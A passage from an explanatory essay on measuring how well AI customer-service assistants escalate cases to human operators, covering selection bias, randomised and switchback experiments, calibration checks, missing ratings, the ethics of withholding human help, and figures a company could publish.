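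Measurement should continue after a session ends if the problem is still unsolved. A guest whose refund never arrives may phone four days later. Zendesk counts one user's visits through different channels or devices as separate interactions, which is reasonable for billing but would make this problem look like two unrelated cases. The chain needs an identifier for the problem, such as the booking number combined with the disputed payment, and staff and software should attach it to every later contact. The chain should also limit who can see these linked records and how long it keeps them, because they reveal more about a guest than one chat does.

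Counting by problem instead of by conversation can change the result completely. If a guest leaves two chats in frustration and reaches a person in the third, two-thirds of the conversations count as contained, even though the assistant didn't solve the guest's problem.

Fin's recontact rate covers 24, 48 or 72 hours, so it would not count the guest who returns after four days. Its denominator is also unusual, because the rate divides the conversations that began soon after an earlier one ended in a resolution by all conversations, rather than by all resolutions. It includes any new conversation from the same customer, so a happy guest who returns to ask about parking raises it.

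### Why escalated cases look worse

Even with complete records, comparing the problems the assistant escalated with the ones it kept is misleading, because a good router escalates the harder cases.

Suppose the assistant solves 95% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones, while operators solve 98% and 70%. The router escalates 200 easy and 800 hard cases to operators and leaves the assistant 8,500 easy and 500 hard ones. Operators then solve 756 of their 1,000 cases, or 76%, and the assistant solves 8,275 of its 9,000, or 92%. Comparing these two rates makes escalation appear harmful, although operators are better at both kinds of case and the assistant would have solved only 510 of the 1,000 escalated cases.

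The effect of escalating a case is

outcome if escalated − outcome if not escalated

for that same case. In the example it averages 24.6 percentage points across the escalated cases. But a company only ever observes one of the two outcomes, and the cases for which it sees the first differ from those for which it sees the second. This is selection bias.

Comparing cases of similar difficulty reduces the bias, but only to the extent that the company recorded what made them difficult. The Taobao study matched chats on twelve characteristics and still couldn't account for customers who became angry halfway through.

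### Randomising the router

An experiment avoids this bias through random assignment. The simplest kind is an A/B test of two routers, like the one Intercom ran on Fin. The chain should assign guests rather than messages or conversations, so that someone who returns about the same problem gets the same router. It should also compare outcomes for all guests in each group. Comparing only the escalated guests would bring the bias back, because the two routers escalate different people.

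The difference in success between the groups is the effect of the whole router. Dividing by the difference in escalation rates gives the effect of each extra escalation:

(success with B − success with A) / (escalation rate with B − escalation rate with A)

Suppose the chain had kept showing the button to a random half of its guests and hidden it from the others, with the same results as before. The calculation would be (0.87 − 0.80) / (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.7, so ten more escalations would solve seven more problems.

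This second figure requires two assumptions. The choice of router must affect success only by changing who gets escalated, and the eager router must escalate everyone the reluctant one would. Hiding a button could easily violate the first assumption, since guests who look for it and can't find it may also become less patient with the assistant. The difference between the groups would still be a valid estimate of the effect of hiding the button.

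Small effects take a lot of traffic to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change from 87%, the chain would need about 18,000 guests in each group, or nearly four months of conversations. For a three-point change, 2,000 in each group would be enough.

### Randomising borderline cases

To check whether its threshold is right without testing a different router, a company can randomise only the cases near that threshold. The hotel's threshold for questions about payments is 0.90, so the software could choose at random between answering and handing over whenever the assistant's estimated probability of being right falls between 0.87 and 0.93.

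Randomising in this range costs little because answering and escalating are almost equally good there. At 0.87, answering has an expected cost of $7.80 and escalating costs $6. At 0.93, answering costs $4.20 and escalating still costs $6. The worse choice therefore costs at most $1.80 more, and if cases are spread evenly across the range, randomising costs the hotel an average of about 45 cents per case.

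The experiment also tests the assistant's calibration. If the assistant is right only 75% of the time on these cases, it is overconfident, and the hotel should hand over more of them. But the experiment gives no direct evidence about cases far from the threshold. An assistant could be well calibrated around 0.90 but badly overconfident when it is 99% sure, and mistakes there go unnoticed. The hotel could also send operators a small random sample of those cases.

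A company that doesn't want to randomise can compare cases just below the confidence threshold, which it escalates, with cases just above it, which it doesn't. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. It works if nothing else changes at the threshold. If the assistant also warns guests about delays whenever its confidence falls below the same 0.90 threshold, the company can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the operator.

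### When customers share a queue

Both kinds of experiment assume that one guest's treatment doesn't affect another guest's outcome. That assumption fails when everyone waits for the same operators.

Suppose router A escalates 20% of the chain's 10,000 monthly conversations, router B escalates 30%, and operators can handle 2,600 cases a month. During an experiment with half the guests on each router, operators receive 2,500 cases and can just keep up. B solves more problems, so the chain adopts it for everyone. Now 3,000 cases arrive each month and the queue grows. The experiment didn't reveal this backlog because only half the guests used B. Any delay that B's guests caused also affected A's guests, so it didn't appear in the comparison.

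The chain could instead choose a router at random each day and use it for every guest. This switchback design exposes the queue to the full effect of each router. Its main weakness is that the effects of one day can carry over into the next. The chain could leave the first hour or two of each day out of the analysis while the old queue clears, and credit a guest's final outcome to the router in use when the problem first came in. The experiment would also need many days, because 60 days provide only 60 randomised units, however many guests write in. The chain should balance the routers across weekdays and weekends.

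Some effects last much longer than a night. Gibson (2026), in *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience*, reports that only 27% of customers in Gartner's survey would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but a router that frustrates guests on Monday may affect who uses the assistant for months afterward. A daily switchback can't measure such a lasting effect, so the chain would need to keep some guests on the same router for a long time.

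Assigning by worker suits questions about how people and AI share the work. Alibaba gave the AI to a random group of workers on Taobao, which let researchers measure how it affected the chats those workers handled themselves. If the company had randomised chats instead, each worker would have had some chats with the AI and some without, and researchers couldn't have measured this spillover. Assigning by worker doesn't fully solve the queue problem, though, because if workers with the AI finish sooner and take more chats from a shared queue, the other workers' customers wait less too.

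The analysis also has to allow for the similarity between chats that the same person handles. With n chats, m per worker and a correlation of ρ between one worker's chats, the experiment is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent chats. Taobao's 680,676 chats came from 647 workers, or about 1,050 each. If ρ were only 0.01, they would be worth about 59,000. The researchers dealt with this by clustering their margins of error by worker.

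### Missing ratings and late outcomes

Random assignment doesn't help with outcomes that nobody records. On Taobao, the 17% of chats that received a rating averaged 3.57 out of five. The average across all chats would be 1.44 if every unrated chat had received a one, and 4.76 if they had all received a five. Neither extreme is realistic, but the ratings alone can't rule out most of the averages in between.

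In the Taobao study, the share of customers who left ratings was similar in both groups and stable over time. This makes it less likely that a difference in ratings between the groups came from who chose to respond. It doesn't rule this out, because the AI could have led more angry customers and fewer contented ones to leave ratings. A better method is to choose a few hundred customers at random, ask each one a week later whether the problem is solved, and follow up with those who don't reply.

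Products can also score the same ratings differently. If half of the users who leave a rating choose the middle of five options and half choose the top one, Fin reports 50% satisfaction because it counts the middle option, a neutral face, as negative, while Microsoft reports an average of four out of five.

The period for measuring an outcome should depend on the problem. Three days is enough for a forgotten password but too short for a refund that takes a week. The chain should fix the period before the experiment starts and keep the groups separate until that period has passed for the last guest. Alibaba gave the AI to everyone the day after its experiment ended, so some customers in the control group who came back within seven days would have encountered the new system. That probably had little effect on how many returned, but would have made it harder to compare how many in each group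 eventually had their problem solved.

### Withholding a person

An experiment that hides the route to a person deliberately gives some customers worse service, and it may soon be illegal in some places. New York City's draft rule would require businesses to provide automated help in a "reasonable and timely manner", as Sundaram reports. Failing to tell customers clearly at the start that they aren't dealing with a human representative would also be a deceptive practice, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*. That would rule out a test in which a supervisory agent poses as a member of staff. The rule isn't final, and public comments close in December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026).

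Brinsa describes one of those comments, from a pharmacy customer who spent more than four minutes yelling at an AI phone system just to leave a voicemail about a prescription. An experiment that counted contained calls could have recorded this call as a success.

A company can learn most of what it needs without refusing anyone. Every guest who asks for a person should get one, whichever group they are in, and signs of danger should always lead to the full response. The chain can still randomise decisions it could reasonably make either way, such as whether the assistant offers a person after one failed answer or two, or how much detail goes in the operator's note.

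Randomising the offer is particularly useful. If guests who get an early offer reach a person more often, the formula for the effect of each extra escalation applies here too. The result describes only guests whose choice depends on the offer. It doesn't cover guests who would have demanded a person anyway, but the chain doesn't need an experiment to decide whether to escalate for them.

Before the experiment starts, the chain should decide what would end it early, such as a rise in disputed payments, and give someone outside the team that built the router the authority to stop it.

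### Figures a company could publish

An outsider could judge a company's escalation fairly well from six figures, published together every quarter:

- the number of problems customers brought, and the share solved within a stated period by anyone
- the share of customers asking for a person who reached one, with the median wait and the wait that one in ten exceeded
- the escalation rate, and the abandonment rate before an answer, after an answer and in the queue
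- the seven-day retrial rate, separately for problems that the AI and people handled
- the estimated number of missed escalations, with the size of the sample that reviewers read
- the number of cases of serious harm, and how the company looked for them

A company should publish each figure with its definition and denominator. When a definition changes, it should report the figure under both the old and new definitions for a while. Intercom, for example, let businesses switch between its old and new resolution rates on standard dashboards for about a month.

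Salesforce already publishes part of this in weekly performance figures for the assistant on its help site. It says visitors can see how many conversations the assistant has handled and how many went to people. Internally, it tracks 35 metrics, including escalation rate and customer satisfaction, on a scorecard that updates every two hours, according to Tableau's *Agentforce on Salesforce Help*. Salesforce has also begun to separate customers who ask for a person immediately from those the assistant failed to help, which makes its escalation rate easier to interpret. But none of the eight metrics on its public list measures whether a customer's problem was solved after the handoff.

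The Taobao paper gives retrial rates and ratings for AI and human chats, but only for one month in 2024. OpenAI has published a quarterly count of its reports to the police, but not the number of conversations its staff reviewed. Intercom, Zendesk, Microsoft and HubSpot publish their metric definitions, but the dashboards that use them belong to the businesses that buy the software. A hotel chain with such a dashboard could publish its escalation rate immediately, but it would have to connect the assistant's records to those of its operators and its payment system before it could publish the share of problems solved.
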